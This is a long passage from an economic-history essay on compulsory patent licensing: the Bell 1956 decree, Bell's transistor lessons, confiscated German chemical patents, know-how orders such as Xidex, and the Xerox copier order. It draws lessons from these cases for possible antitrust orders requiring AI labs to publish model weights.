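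The economists also checked whether departing researchers could explain the increase in citations. Several important researchers, including William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, left Bell Labs around this time and could have taken their knowledge to new companies. But citations from former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell after the decree, relative to the controls. The increase came from inventors with no connection to Bell. It also remained when the economists excluded computer patents, and when they excluded citations connected with IBM and RCA, which signed their own decrees in 1956 and 1958.

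A second test measured total new patents in each narrow field of technology. In fields with at least one freed Bell patent, other companies' applications rose by about 25 percent compared with similar fields without one, and the gap kept growing in the 1960s. The claim that the decree had a lasting effect rests on this result. However, the fields with Bell patents already had much more patenting, and they started to pull ahead in 1953, before anyone could have expected free licences. The economists connect the early start with the transistor, which Bell had begun to license in 1952 while the suit was still pending. The increase remains when computer patents are excluded, but the citation estimate is still the better guide to the decree's own effect.

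### Who gained

Most of the increase in citations came from young and small inventors, which Watzinger and colleagues defined as companies or individuals whose first patent was less than ten years old when they cited Bell and who had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from this group were 0.014 a year above the expected 0.044, an increase of 32 percent. Citations from everyone else rose by about 6 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. Young and small inventors had made only a third of all citations to Bell's patents, but they produced about 70 percent of the increase.

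Bargaining power is a likely reason. Before the decree, Bell licensed its patents mainly to get access to other companies' patents. A large electronics firm could offer its own patents in exchange, but a new firm had little that Bell wanted and would have had to pay the full rate, if it got a licence at all. After 1956, a new firm only had to apply. Bell could still ask for patents in return, but it had to pay for them and could no longer refuse applicants that had none.

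The economists sorted the citing patents by the industry most likely to use them. Almost all the additional citations came from patents unrelated to telephone equipment, and a large part came from measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again concluded that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

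The decree gave companies in these other industries access to Bell's patents, but it also guaranteed that Bell would never compete with them. A start-up making electronic instruments might have invested more because the country's best industrial laboratory could not enter its market. The economists assume the ban left competition in those markets unchanged, since Bell wasn't selling in them anyway. That is reasonable for existing competition but less convincing for the fear of future competition. The four companies with earlier access to Bell's patents also provide some evidence that the ban doesn't explain the gain, because it protected them as well and they didn't cite Bell more. But the newcomers who produced most of the gain may also have had the most to fear from Bell.

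### Why free patents did so little for telephone equipment

Watzinger and colleagues argue that the licences failed in Bell's own market because Bell still controlled the customers. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A manufacturer could copy Bell's best designs for free, but it still couldn't sell the result to the companies that ran most of the network or to the people who used it.

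From 1911, Bell's rules prohibited customers from attaching anything to a telephone without permission. Bell applied them even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't hear the conversation. The FCC sided with Bell in 1951, but the cup's makers got an appeals court to overturn the decision. Customers had no general right to connect other companies' equipment until the FCC issued a series of decisions beginning in 1968.

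People involved in the case understood the problem. In May 1954, almost two years before the decree, Barnes dismissed licensing for a reasonable fee as "only good window dressing", because Western Electric's exclusive position would prevent competitors from catching up. After the decree, a witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Barnes still signed the decree for the government and later defended it, arguing that confining Bell to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and stop it from shutting out other suppliers.

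The statistical evidence on telephone equipment is less conclusive than this history. The working paper estimates that patents related to telephone equipment received 0.003 additional citations a year from young and small inventors, compared with 0.011 for patents in all other fields. But telephone patents from such inventors rarely cited Bell. The expected number of citations without the decree was only about 0.009 a year, so an extra 0.003 would be an increase of around a third, similar to the increase elsewhere. The estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or quite large. The test that counted all new patents found an increase in telecommunications about half the size of the increase in other fields. The decree clearly added little to innovation in telephone equipment in absolute terms, but the data can't show that it added nothing.

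The result for telephone equipment is more relevant to AI labs than the headline figure of 17 percent. In an antitrust case, a court that ordered a lab to publish a model would be trying to help the lab's competitors, and Bell's competitors benefited least from the decree. The Bell case suggests that the most likely beneficiaries would be new companies using the model in businesses the lab had not entered. That might be a good reason for Congress to require publication, but it would be less persuasive to a judge who, as in the Microsoft case, wanted the remedy to match the violation.

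### What the estimates leave out

Citations are an incomplete measure of innovation. A factory that used a free Bell patent to make an existing product more cheaply would not appear in the figures unless it also patented something new. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation doesn't always mean the inventor learned from the earlier patent. Part of the increase might also be a shift from citing other patents, if companies chose Bell's technology over equally good alternatives because it was free. The economists checked for this and found no sign that it explained their result.

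The estimate of the decree's economic value is much less reliable than the citation count. The working paper puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, and the published version raises this to $5.8 billion. The economists based the earlier figure on existing estimates of patent values in each field, which were derived from how share prices moved when companies received patents. They calculated that each freed Bell patent led to about $121,000 of additional value a year, and multiplied this by 7,820 patents and six years.

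The economists acknowledge that the result is an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody would have made the later inventions without the Bell patents they cited. Some inventors would surely have found another way, or paid Bell's fee. The values also come from publicly traded companies, whereas most of the additional patents came from small firms and individuals, whose inventions may have been worth more or less than the average.

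The calculation also leaves out any costs. A company that expects to lose its patents may invest less in research, and a study of one decree can't show how other companies changed their plans after seeing what happened to Bell. Bell itself had less reason than most companies to cut research, because regulators set its rates to give it a return on its investment.

### How Bell got around the cut-off date

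The decree gave Bell a reason to delay its patents. Any patent issued before 24 January 1956 was free to everyone, but Bell could charge for later ones. Bell must have known roughly what the decree would say by the first half of 1955, because from then on its pending applications took longer to become patents.

Watzinger and colleagues found the delay by comparing Bell's applications with similar ones from other companies. Applications from 1949 became patents at about the same rate in both groups. But from early 1955, Bell's 1953 applications were significantly less likely to become patents than those of the other companies. No known document shows Bell admitting to the delay, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The delay doesn't distort the main estimate, which uses only patents published before 1949. However, it made companies pay for some inventions they would otherwise have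 received for free, and these would have been among Bell's newest.

An order covering every AI model finished before a certain date would create the same temptation to delay, and a lab could probably do so more easily than Bell. Bell's applications were on file with a government office, but a lab decides for itself when a model is finished and could hold back its best one until the date had passed.

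### The House report and the second suit

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". By 1957 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives was investigating whether the decree had been in the public interest, and in its 1959 report it called the decree "devoid of merit and ineffective" for the purposes of the antitrust laws. The subcommittee mainly objected that AT&T still owned Western Electric and bought equipment from it. It thought the patent licences could help manufacturers only in fields unrelated to the telephone business.

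The economists' results support that prediction, but they also make the subcommittee's verdict look too harsh. The subcommittee judged the decree by its effect on competition in telephone equipment, where it failed. It could not yet have known how much other industries would gain from the patents. Those gains were largely accidental, and came about because the decree covered every patent Bell owned.

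The Justice Department eventually agreed with the subcommittee about the telephone market. In 1974 it sued AT&T again, partly because the 1956 decree had left the company's structure intact. Customers could by then buy telephones from other manufacturers, but AT&T required a protective device between those telephones and its network, and rivals complained that AT&T was slow to supply it. The Defense Department again objected to a breakup, but this time it lost. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local operating companies. It kept Western Electric, contrary to the 1949 plan, but Western Electric no longer had the same owner as its biggest customers.

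## How much depends on teaching people to use the technology?

The 1956 decree gave companies free use of Bell's patents and let some of them buy manufacturing drawings, but it didn't require anyone to teach them how to use the technology. Bell had already chosen to give lessons on its most important invention, the transistor. Bell Laboratories invented this device, which switches and amplifies electric current, in 1947. It replaced the vacuum tube, which was bulky and often burned out, and later made the microchip possible. In 1952 Bell began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms and showing the buyers how to make transistors.

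### The transistor symposia

No court had ordered this, but the government's suit to break up Bell was still pending. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that Bell's managers didn't want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements.

In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. More than 30 companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on future royalties, or about $245,000 in today's money. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on Bell's course. Sony, then small and struggling, obtained a licence and sold over 1.5 million pocket radios within a few years.

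Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, who also worked on the study of the 1956 decree, measured the effect in much the same way. They took the patents of the Bell researchers who had developed the transistor, left out those the government had kept secret during the war, and matched 72 of the rest with control patents from other companies, this time using citations from before 1952. From 1953 until they expired, the control patents received about 15 citations a year per 100 patents. The transistor patents gained about 20 more than the controls did, an increase of about 135 percent. With so few patents the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 210 percent. Even the low end is well above the 17 percent estimated for the 1956 decree.

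The transistor also spread to other technical fields more than Bell's other inventions did. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 156 percent from within their own technical field and by about 117 percent from other fields. After the 1956 decree, nearly all the extra citations to Bell's other patents came from the same technical field, even though the inventors citing them worked outside the telephone business.

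The transistor may have been too exceptional an invention for any control patent to be comparable. The most cited control patent, RCA's for a television apparatus, was important but much narrower. Interest in the transistor might also have grown in the 1950s anyway. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared different groups of companies citing the same transistor patents. IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had access through earlier agreements with Bell, increased their citations much less than companies outside the telephone industry did. This makes a general surge of interest a less likely explanation. The economists still can't say whether the licences produced inventions that nobody would otherwise have made, or only led people to make inventions sooner.

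Bell cut its transistor royalty from 5 percent of the selling price to 2 percent in 1953, and the 1956 decree ended royalties on its existing patents. Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further. The economists conclude that access mattered more than price. That is reasonable when the royalty is already 2 percent, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a high fee. The advance payment may also have deterred the smallest companies. Young and small inventors produced about 30 percent of the increase in citations to the transistor patents, compared with about 70 percent of the increase after the 1956 decree. Transistor research itself may instead have been too expensive for many of them.

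### Lessons or licences?

To find out how much the teaching mattered, Nagler and colleagues obtained the attendance lists from AT&T's archives and a list of the first licensees, then matched the names to companies that later cited the transistor patents. The table shows citations per year per 100 patents, calculated from their estimates.

| Citing companies | Citations to control patents | Extra citations to transistor patents | Increase |
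|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a symposium | 1.1 | 6.6 | 612% |
| Did not attend | 13.7 | 13.6 | 99% |
| Neither attended nor held one of the first licences | 10.8 | 12.1 | 112% |

Companies that attended a symposium increased their citations about sevenfold, while those that didn't attend roughly doubled theirs. But the second group had far more companies and produced two-thirds of the extra citations. Companies could evidently build on the transistor without attending.

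The symposia's effect on the companies that did attend is harder to measure. Those companies were probably the ones most eager to work on transistors, and might have pulled ahead without any lessons. The others may have been taught too, since training came with the licence and the economists don't have a full list of the companies that, like Sony, bought one later. Bell also published the contents of the symposia in two volumes, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". To isolate the effect of the lessons properly, one would need some companies, preferably chosen at random, to get the licence without them, which Bell never arranged.

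Companies can also gain know-how by hiring people who have it. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, a Bell transistor expert, and later became one of the largest technology companies in the world. But citations from former Bell inventors and their collaborators did not rise after the licensing began. Almost all the growth in citations came from people with no connection to Bell, who must have learned from the lessons, the books, the patents or their own experiments.

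### Patents without a teacher

American chemical companies had a much harder time with the German patents that the US government seized in the First World War. German firms dominated the chemistry behind synthetic dyes and many drugs, and between 1900 and 1910 they received 70 percent of US patents for synthetic organic compounds. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and its amendments, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922, but the former owners had no wish to help those firms use them.

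In *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act*, Moser and Voena (2012) sorted almost 129,000 patents granted between 1875 and 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. They compared changes in American patenting after 1918 between the 336 fields with at least one licensed enemy patent and the other fields. Relative to the other fields, each licensed field gained about 0.15 extra American patents a year, an increase of nearly 25 percent on the average of 0.62.

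American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But the result was similar when the economists looked at all the patents firms could have licensed, whether or not anyone did. French inventors, who couldn't get these licences, showed no increase in the same fields. The wartime absence of German competitors doesn't explain the American increase very well either, because German inventors were patenting heavily in the United States again by 1925, before most of the increase happened.

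That increase took most of a decade to arrive. It first becomes clear in patents granted in 1927 and reaches its full size only in 1931. Patents took about three years to grant, so inventors applied for the 1931 patents in about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences were issued.

The confiscated German patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but were vague about the catalysts, and American firms needed nearly ten years to replicate it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machinery along with its patents, but the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors,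 and nobody left at the plant knew how to run the machines. Winthrop could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell.

American companies learned mainly by trying, so a licence was valuable partly because it let them practise. When Moser and Voena looked at du Pont separately, patents licensed to du Pont raised its later patenting about four times as much as those licensed to other firms.

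Bell's lessons probably explain some of the difference between an immediate jump in citations and a delay of almost ten years. But American electronics companies already had good engineers in 1952, while American chemists in 1919 were far behind the Germans. The two studies also measured different things. An inventor can cite a transistor patent while still trying to improve on it, whereas Moser and Voena counted only new patents that American inventors had obtained.

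### When courts ordered the lessons

Some American antitrust orders tried to spare competitors this kind of struggle by making a company share its know-how. The least demanding was a 1953 consent decree in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric & Manufacturing Company*, which ended a suit over an agreement between Westinghouse and the German electrical firm Siemens. Westinghouse had to dedicate the patents it had acquired from Siemens to the public and let anyone examine and copy, on reasonable terms, the technical information Siemens had sent it. The papers were at the Westinghouse plant in East Pittsburgh, in whatever form the company kept them, and nobody had to explain them. It is unclear whether anyone benefited. Westinghouse told the government that none of the patents was basic, and that it had been licensing them at reasonable rates since before the Second World War.

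Other decrees were more specific about what counted as know-how. The consent decree in *United States v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Co* (1969) required 3M to hand over its raw material specifications, instructions to machine operators, quality tests and production line layout.

The polyethylene case has the best evidence on results. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed the plastic in the 1930s, and du Pont and Union Carbide were its only American producers. In 1952 Judge Ryan of the federal court in New York found that ICI and du Pont had restrained trade by licensing their technology exclusively to each other. He ordered ICI to license its patents for a reasonable royalty and give each licensee a manual describing the methods ICI was using on 30 June 1950. Licensees could use the manual only in the United States and had to keep it secret for 15 years.

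According to a later ruling in the same case, *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries, Ltd* (1966), ICI admitted that the manuals alone would not have prepared its licensees to compete. ICI had opened a better plant in 1952, and one built to the 1950 methods would have cost two-thirds more to build and about twice as much to run. So ICI sold four companies the newer methods, along with training for their managers, operators and researchers, help designing and starting up their factories, and the right to inspect its own.

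According to Lovett's 1969 doctoral thesis, *Patents and Headstarts*, which used Federal Trade Commission data, buyers of the package had to put $500,000 down and pay at least $2 million in all. Six companies still took licences promptly, and the two companies that were producing in 1952 soon had six competitors. National output grew from about 100 million pounds in 1952 to more than a billion in 1959, and the price fell from 47 cents a pound to about 16 cents in 1968. The new producers also did their own research, and obtained 54 of the 134 patents that Lovett counted on making this kind of polyethylene between 1953 and 1963.

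Demand for plastics was growing fast, so output would have risen and prices would probably have fallen even without the order. Lovett guessed that only four or five firms could have entered if the patents had stayed closed. The original producers also kept much of their advantage. Du Pont and Union Carbide remained profitable, while some newcomers lost money for four or five years because their process was inefficient, their plastic was worse, or their plants were too small or half idle.

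A related plastic, high-density polyethylene, gives a rough idea of how much the know-how mattered. Phillips Petroleum sold its process as a complete package of patents and manufacturing methods, and Phillips and its three licensees all began production in 1957 or 1958. The German chemist Karl Ziegler offered little more than "recipes for catalysts", as Fortune put it, and his licensees had to work out much of the manufacturing themselves. Some were slow to start, and Monsanto did not begin until 1967. But the industry had too much capacity by then, so a company might have had good reasons to wait.

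The polyethylene order also confirms the economist Gilbert's warning that orders to share know-how can cause endless disputes. National Distillers, one of the four companies that ICI had trained, agreed to sell a polyethylene process to a Japanese firm for about $6 million. ICI sued, arguing that the sale would give away its secrets, and National Distillers replied that it had developed the process itself. The Justice Department then challenged ICI's secrecy terms. In 1966, 14 years after the original judgment, Judge Ryan still had to explain what it meant.

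Kodak's 1954 decree combined teaching with access to customers. Kodak sold more than 90 percent of American colour film and included processing in the price, so it also did more than 90 percent of colour processing. The decree banned this bundling and required Kodak to license its processing technology and give technical help to anyone entering the business. By about 1968 Kodak was processing less than 5 percent of its own film, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, filed when Kodak later had the decree ended. This is a much larger change than any in light bulbs or telephone equipment. But nobody can tell how much of it the technical help caused, because rivals could have sold very little processing while the price of every roll of Kodak film already included it.

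The order that required the most thorough teaching was the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Xidex Corporation* (1983). Xidex made microfilm for duplicating documents and had bought two competitors. One purchase raised its share of American sales of vesicular film, a type of this microfilm, from 67 to 93 percent. In a settlement, Xidex agreed to sell the technology it had acquired in that purchase and to license its own vesicular technology to any company that seriously intended to make the film.

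A licensee could send people to train with Xidex's staff for up to 12 months, until the licensee's managers were satisfied that the trainees could make film similar to Xidex's. It received the manuals, blueprints and formula books, and could tour the Xidex factory twice. For three years after that, the two companies would meet every six months to deal with problems and discuss new developments. Xidex also had to sell each licensee a resin that the licensee couldn't buy elsewhere and, during the first year, finished film to resell. The licensee paid for the training and paid a royalty until the end of 1988.

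It is unclear whether any company learned to compete with Xidex this way. The commission's chairman, James Miller, voted for the order but worried that it would discourage innovation and was reluctant to use the remedy again except in very unusual circumstances.

### Using a model and building the next one

A company that received an AI model's weights would need much less teaching than these manufacturers did. Winthrop could not run the Bayer machines it had, but anyone with suitable hardware and software can run a published model without understanding how the lab made it.

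Some practical knowledge would still be useful. A very large model has to run across many chips at once, and doing that cheaply for thousands of customers takes skill. Fine-tuning can make a model better at one task and worse at others. A reluctant lab could publish its weights with as little explanation as possible, much as BASF kept quiet about its catalysts. An order would therefore have to cover the architecture, the code for running the model and proper documentation. It could also follow the standard in the Xidex settlement and require that a competent recipient be able to get results similar to the lab's.

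A recipient trying to build a better model than the published one would be more like du Pont with its green indigo. The weights would give the recipient a head start, but they would not reveal the lab's training methods or its failed experiments. The lab's researchers may know much of this only from experience and may never have written it down.

To enable more companies to build frontier models, a regulator would have to order something closer to the Xidex package, including training data, code, records of experiments and regular access to the lab's staff. Carrying out the order would be slow and intrusive, and the researchers who taught other companies would have less time for research. Their lessons would also go out of date quickly. ICI's methods of June 1950 were already a poor guide to building a plant two years later, and methods for training AI models change at least as fast. The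 Xidex settlement dealt with this by including later improvements, but requiring a lab to share its improvements also gives it less reason to make them.

Hiring is an easier way to pass on this kind of knowledge. The Xidex settlement barred the company from using certain secrecy agreements to stop the buyer of the divested technology from hiring former employees of the businesses Xidex had bought. A similar term could free an AI lab's former researchers to use what they know at a competitor, without the lab having to teach anyone.

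Publishing weights and sharing training methods would help the technology spread in different ways. Published weights would mostly help people use the model and adapt it to new purposes, probably within months, because they would not have to learn how to make one first. The transistor's spread into other fields is an encouraging precedent only up to a point, because Bell taught its licensees to manufacture transistors as well as to use them in radios. Publishing a model would be more like giving everyone an unlimited supply of one type of transistor. That would have been enough for radio makers, but not for Kilby, who also needed to know how transistors were made. Sharing training methods would do more to create new developers of frontier models, but it would take years and help only companies that could also afford the compute.

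## Why did licensing open the copier market to Xerox's rivals?

Free patents did little for Bell's competitors in telephone equipment, and they left the same few companies in control of the lamp market. But under a 1975 order, Xerox agreed to license its copier patents cheaply to almost anyone, and by 1977 its competitors were winning most of the new business in a market that Xerox had recently had to itself.

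### How Xerox kept competitors out

In the 1930s Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, worked out how to copy a page using static electricity and dry powder, a process later called xerography. IBM turned him down three times. A small company, later renamed Xerox, eventually took up the invention and delivered its first automatic plain-paper copier, the 914, in March 1960. Competing machines needed specially coated paper. By 1970 Xerox's annual revenue had risen from $47 million to $1.7 billion, according to Judge Meskill (1981) in *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation*.

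Xerox licensed its patents for coated-paper copiers but not for plain-paper ones. SCM, an American maker of office machines, asked repeatedly for a plain-paper licence in the 1960s and never got one. In January 1973 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Xerox of monopolising the market. According to the FTC's complaint, printed with the eventual order in *In the Matter of Xerox Corporation* (1975), Xerox received about 95 percent of American revenue from plain-paper copiers and their supplies in 1971.

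*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak 2023) counts more than 2,000 Xerox patents. The FTC alleged that Xerox had deliberately made this collection large, complex and hard to map, and had tried to replace expired patents with new ones covering the same technology. A company designing its own plain-paper copier could not easily tell which patents it might infringe, and Xerox was quick to sue. The FTC also objected to Xerox's pricing, its policy of leasing machines and refusing to sell them, and its control of Rank Xerox, the affiliate that sold its copiers abroad.

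Xerox settled in July 1975 without admitting it had broken the law. Its chief executive, Peter McColough, later said he wanted the company to get back to running its business, since it was also fighting several private lawsuits. David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, recalled that McColough expected to lose little of the market because the company still had its sales force and its name.

The settlement may have given competitors more than a court would have. In SCM's own suit against Xerox, a jury found damages that came to $111.3 million after the usual tripling. The trial judge refused to award them, and the appeals court agreed in 1981 because it found that none of Xerox's patent conduct had contributed to an antitrust violation. Goetz and Schwartz (1981), in *Industry structure investigations*, thought nobody could judge the FTC's order without first deciding how to reconcile the aims of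 patent and antitrust law.

### What Xerox had to share

Any company, American or foreign, could apply for a licence unless a foreign government controlled it. The applicant could choose three patents to use for free. Xerox could then charge 0.5 percent of a product's revenue for each further patent it used, up to a maximum of 1.5 percent. A maker therefore paid the same rate for a copier that used six Xerox patents as for one that used 600, and no longer had to work out exactly which patents it needed.

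The licences covered Xerox's foreign patents, including those of Rank Xerox and of Fuji Xerox, its affiliate in Japan. This mattered to Japanese manufacturers because they needed permission both to make copiers at home and to sell them in the United States. The licences also covered new patents issued up to July 1981, and later ones if Xerox had applied by July 1978. Xerox could hold back its patents on colour copiers for up to three years.

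Xerox could ask for patents in return, usually one for each patent it licensed beyond the first three. In most cases Xerox had to wait four years before it could use them, and the licensee could charge a reasonable royalty. The delay did not apply to IBM's patents.

The order covered know-how too, but on much narrower terms. For five years, companies other than IBM that licensed Xerox's American patents could ask for the written materials it used to make and service copiers, such as blueprints, formulas, manuals and quality tests. The documents had to be good enough for an experienced manufacturer of similar machines to make Xerox's products. Xerox had to clarify them in writing where necessary, but it did not have to train anyone or open its factories. It could charge for copying and for its staff's time, and could require licensees to keep the material secret and use it only for manufacturing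 in the United States.

A Japanese company making copiers in Japan could therefore use Xerox's patents but not its blueprints. The American chemical firms of the 1920s had struggled for years to use German patents without instructions, but the Japanese companies evidently managed. Canon and Konica already made photographic equipment, Sharp and Toshiba made consumer electronics, and several of these companies had patented copier technology of their own before 1975.

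The FTC also made it easier for Xerox employees to take their knowledge to competitors. Until 1970, Xerox's contracts barred departing employees from working for a competitor for two years. The order prohibited such contracts in Xerox's American copier business for ten years, although the company could still forbid former employees to reveal its trade secrets.

### Cheaper copiers and more patents

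More than a dozen companies entered the American plain-paper copier market in the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1977, prices fell more than 30 percent, and Xerox's share of net new placements (machines installed minus machines removed) dropped from nearly 100 percent to less than 20 percent. Mamrak takes these figures from economist Timothy Bresnahan's 1985 study of the industry.

To test whether the order also led to more innovation, Mamrak divided technology into 2,210 narrow classes and counted American patent applications in each from 1970 to 1985, leaving out Xerox's own. The order had opened at least one Xerox patent in 313 classes. In about half of those, Xerox's patents made up less than 0.5 percent of the total, but in 20 they made up more than 10 percent. If licensing encouraged innovation, patenting should have risen most in the classes where Xerox's share was largest. Mamrak compared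 classes within the same broader field so that a field-wide boom would not look like an effect of the order.

After 1975, each additional percentage point in Xerox's share of a patent class went with about 0.19 more patent applications a year from other companies. Across all the classes, this adds up to about 160 extra applications a year, an increase of 1.4 percent. The percentage is low partly because the classes also cover many products besides copiers, and it would probably be much higher for copiers alone. *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, the version published in the Journal of Industrial Economics, reaches the same conclusion about who innovated more.

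The table shows the increase by the applicants' country. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the estimates and standard errors in the 2023 paper.

| Applicants | Extra applications a year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All companies except Xerox | 160 | 5 to 315 |
| Japan | 120 | 15 to 225 |
| United States | 25 | −40 to 90 |
| Other countries | 15 | −5 to 40 |

Japanese applicants produced about three-quarters of the estimated increase, and theirs is the only national figure clearly above zero. Mamrak treats the effect on American companies as essentially nil, but the data can't rule out a moderate gain. The ranges for the Japanese and American estimates also overlap, so the difference between the two countries is uncertain.

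The Japanese gain came almost entirely from established companies, which Mamrak defined as those that filed at least ten American patent applications between 1970 and 1975. It was largest among companies whose earlier patents were in the same fields as Xerox's. Small firms and start-ups showed no significant increase, whereas young and small inventors had produced most of the gain from Bell's patents.

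Mamrak found the same pattern in applications to Japan's own patent office, so these Japanese companies were not simply registering old inventions in a new market. They also built different machines from their American counterparts. IBM and Kodak made large, high-volume copiers, the kind that earned Xerox most of its money, while Canon, Ricoh, Sharp and others made small, cheap ones for offices that needed fewer copies. The share of the Japanese companies' patents that used words such as "compact" or "desktop" rose slightly, to about 12 percent, while the share among the American companies fell.

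### Would the rivals have come anyway?

Competitors had started to enter before the order. IBM launched a plain-paper copier without a licence in 1970, and Litton Industries followed in 1972. Xerox sued both. Bresnahan counts price cuts and lost sales from 1972 onward as effects of the order, but some of them must have happened before it. Kearns thought that even without the order, more competitors would have infringed Xerox's patents and, if sued, made antitrust claims against it.

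Xerox's rivals faced a financial obstacle as well as patents. Almost all of Xerox's customers rented their copiers, and a competitor offering the same terms had to pay for its machines long before the rent covered the cost. A small desktop copier ties up less money than a large one, which may be another reason the Japanese approach worked.

Japanese companies had other advantages unrelated to the FTC. They standardised parts, bought many of them from outside suppliers and automated their factories. Japanese patenting was also growing quickly overall. To account for this, Mamrak compares Japanese companies with one another and finds that those with the most experience in Xerox's fields pulled ahead of the rest after 1975. Companies with similar experience in other countries did not.

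The main weakness of the study is that patent classes with many Xerox patents also contain a lot of copier technology. If Japanese companies had been about to succeed with desktop copiers anyway, patenting would have risen in the same classes. Mamrak's best answer is that patenting followed similar trends in the more and less exposed classes from 1970 to 1975 and diverged only afterwards.

Patent citations provide some further support. Mamrak matched 1,311 of Xerox's patents with similar patents from other companies. After 1975, citations per Xerox patent rose by about 0.02 a year relative to the matched patents, almost the same as the gain for Bell's patents. Most of the increase came between 1977 and 1979, and it soon faded. A boom in copiers could also have caused some of it.

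Japanese companies were already preparing to enter the American market, but the order probably let them enter sooner and with much less risk. IBM could afford years of litigation with Xerox, but a company new to the market might have stayed away or designed a worse machine to avoid the patents. The FTC had also published a first version of the settlement in late 1974, so competitors could start planning several months before the final order. Neither this evidence nor Mamrak's study can show how many years earlier they entered because of the order.

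### Why it worked for copiers and not for telephones

| | Bell, 1956 | Xerox, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle for competitors | Bell's telephone companies bought from Bell's own manufacturer | Patents and the threat of lawsuits |
| Customers | Mostly Bell itself | Offices that could choose another supplier |
| Price of a licence to existing patents | Free | Up to 1.5 percent of revenue |
| Who gained most | Young and small inventors | Established Japanese companies |
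| Where the gain appeared | Mainly outside telephone equipment | Copier technology |

Unlike Bell, Xerox didn't own its customers, so each of the thousands of offices renting its copiers could decide for itself to switch to a cheaper one. Mamrak concludes that licensing can increase innovation in a monopolist's own industry if it removes the main barrier to entry.

The copier market also had many companies that could make good use of the licences. The FTC counted about 25 firms selling office copiers in the United States, 23 of which sold coated-paper machines. They already had customers and service staff, and many needed a better product. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary from the consultancy where Mamrak works, likewise says that entrants must be well placed to use the technology. Newcomers to the lamp industry, by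 contrast, lacked efficient plants and a trusted brand.

The price of the licence seems to have mattered less than these conditions. Unlike Bell's patents, Xerox's were not free, but the fee was at most 1.5 percent, which was small compared with the fall in copier prices. This fits the evidence from the transistor, where ending a 2 percent royalty made no visible difference. Together, these cases suggest that a court worried about confiscating property could let the owner charge a modest fee without undermining the remedy.

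These explanations rest on only a few cases, and the economists worked them out after seeing the results. Xerox's executives misjudged how much their patents mattered, even though they knew the market as well as anyone. A regulator considering an order against an AI lab would have to judge in advance how much the model matters and what competitors would still lack once they had it.

### When the winners are foreign

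American technology companies and their defenders have warned that antitrust action at home will help competitors abroad. A 2020 comment piece in The Wall Street Journal said such action would "shrink American dominance of the world's fastest-growing industry". In an article on the copier study, Mamrak thinks the Xerox case makes these concerns worth investigating. An American agency opened Xerox's patents to its rivals, and the clearest gains in innovation went to Japan. Japanese copier exports to the United States also grew faster after 1975 than exports from other countries or in other industries.

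Americans still benefited as customers. They got cheaper copiers and a wider choice, including small machines that Xerox had shown little interest in while its patents protected it. Total patenting rose even though Xerox's own fell modestly. Mamrak also argues that the Japanese companies succeeded because of their business model, not their nationality, and American companies could have taken the same licences and built desktop copiers too. On this view, blocking the order would have protected Xerox's profits at the expense of offices that needed copiers.

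There is more reason to worry about foreign competitors in AI than there was in copiers. A government could use a frontier model for cyberattacks, intelligence work or weapons research, while copiers had little military value. China is also a rival of the United States, unlike Japan, which was an ally. Chinese labs share some strengths with the Japanese copier makers of 1975, including experienced engineers and low prices. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. If an order made a leading American lab publish its best model, Chinese labs would be among the companies best able to use it.

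But Chinese labs might gain less than the Japanese companies did. Xerox's patents had barred Canon and Ricoh from a market they were otherwise ready to enter, while Chinese labs don't need an American lab's permission to build and sell a model. Published weights would give them that lab's current model but not its methods for training a better one, and American start-ups would get the same weights at the same time. The benefit to China would depend largely on how far behind its labs were when the weights were published, and it would shrink as newer models replaced the published one.

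The FTC excluded companies controlled by foreign governments from the licences and reserved Xerox's blueprints for factories in the United States. A court could write similar limits into a private licence for an AI model, though it would have to rely on every licensee to guard its copy. An order to publish the model could not include such limits, because labs in any country could download the weights.

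Choosing who gets the technology also requires some idea of which competitors will matter. The FTC wrote special restrictions for IBM, and Kearns recalled that Xerox, too, was preoccupied with IBM and Kodak. Xerox had known for years that Japanese companies would enter the market, but its managers did not realise how good and cheap the Japanese copiers would be.

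## What happened when the order covered software or data?

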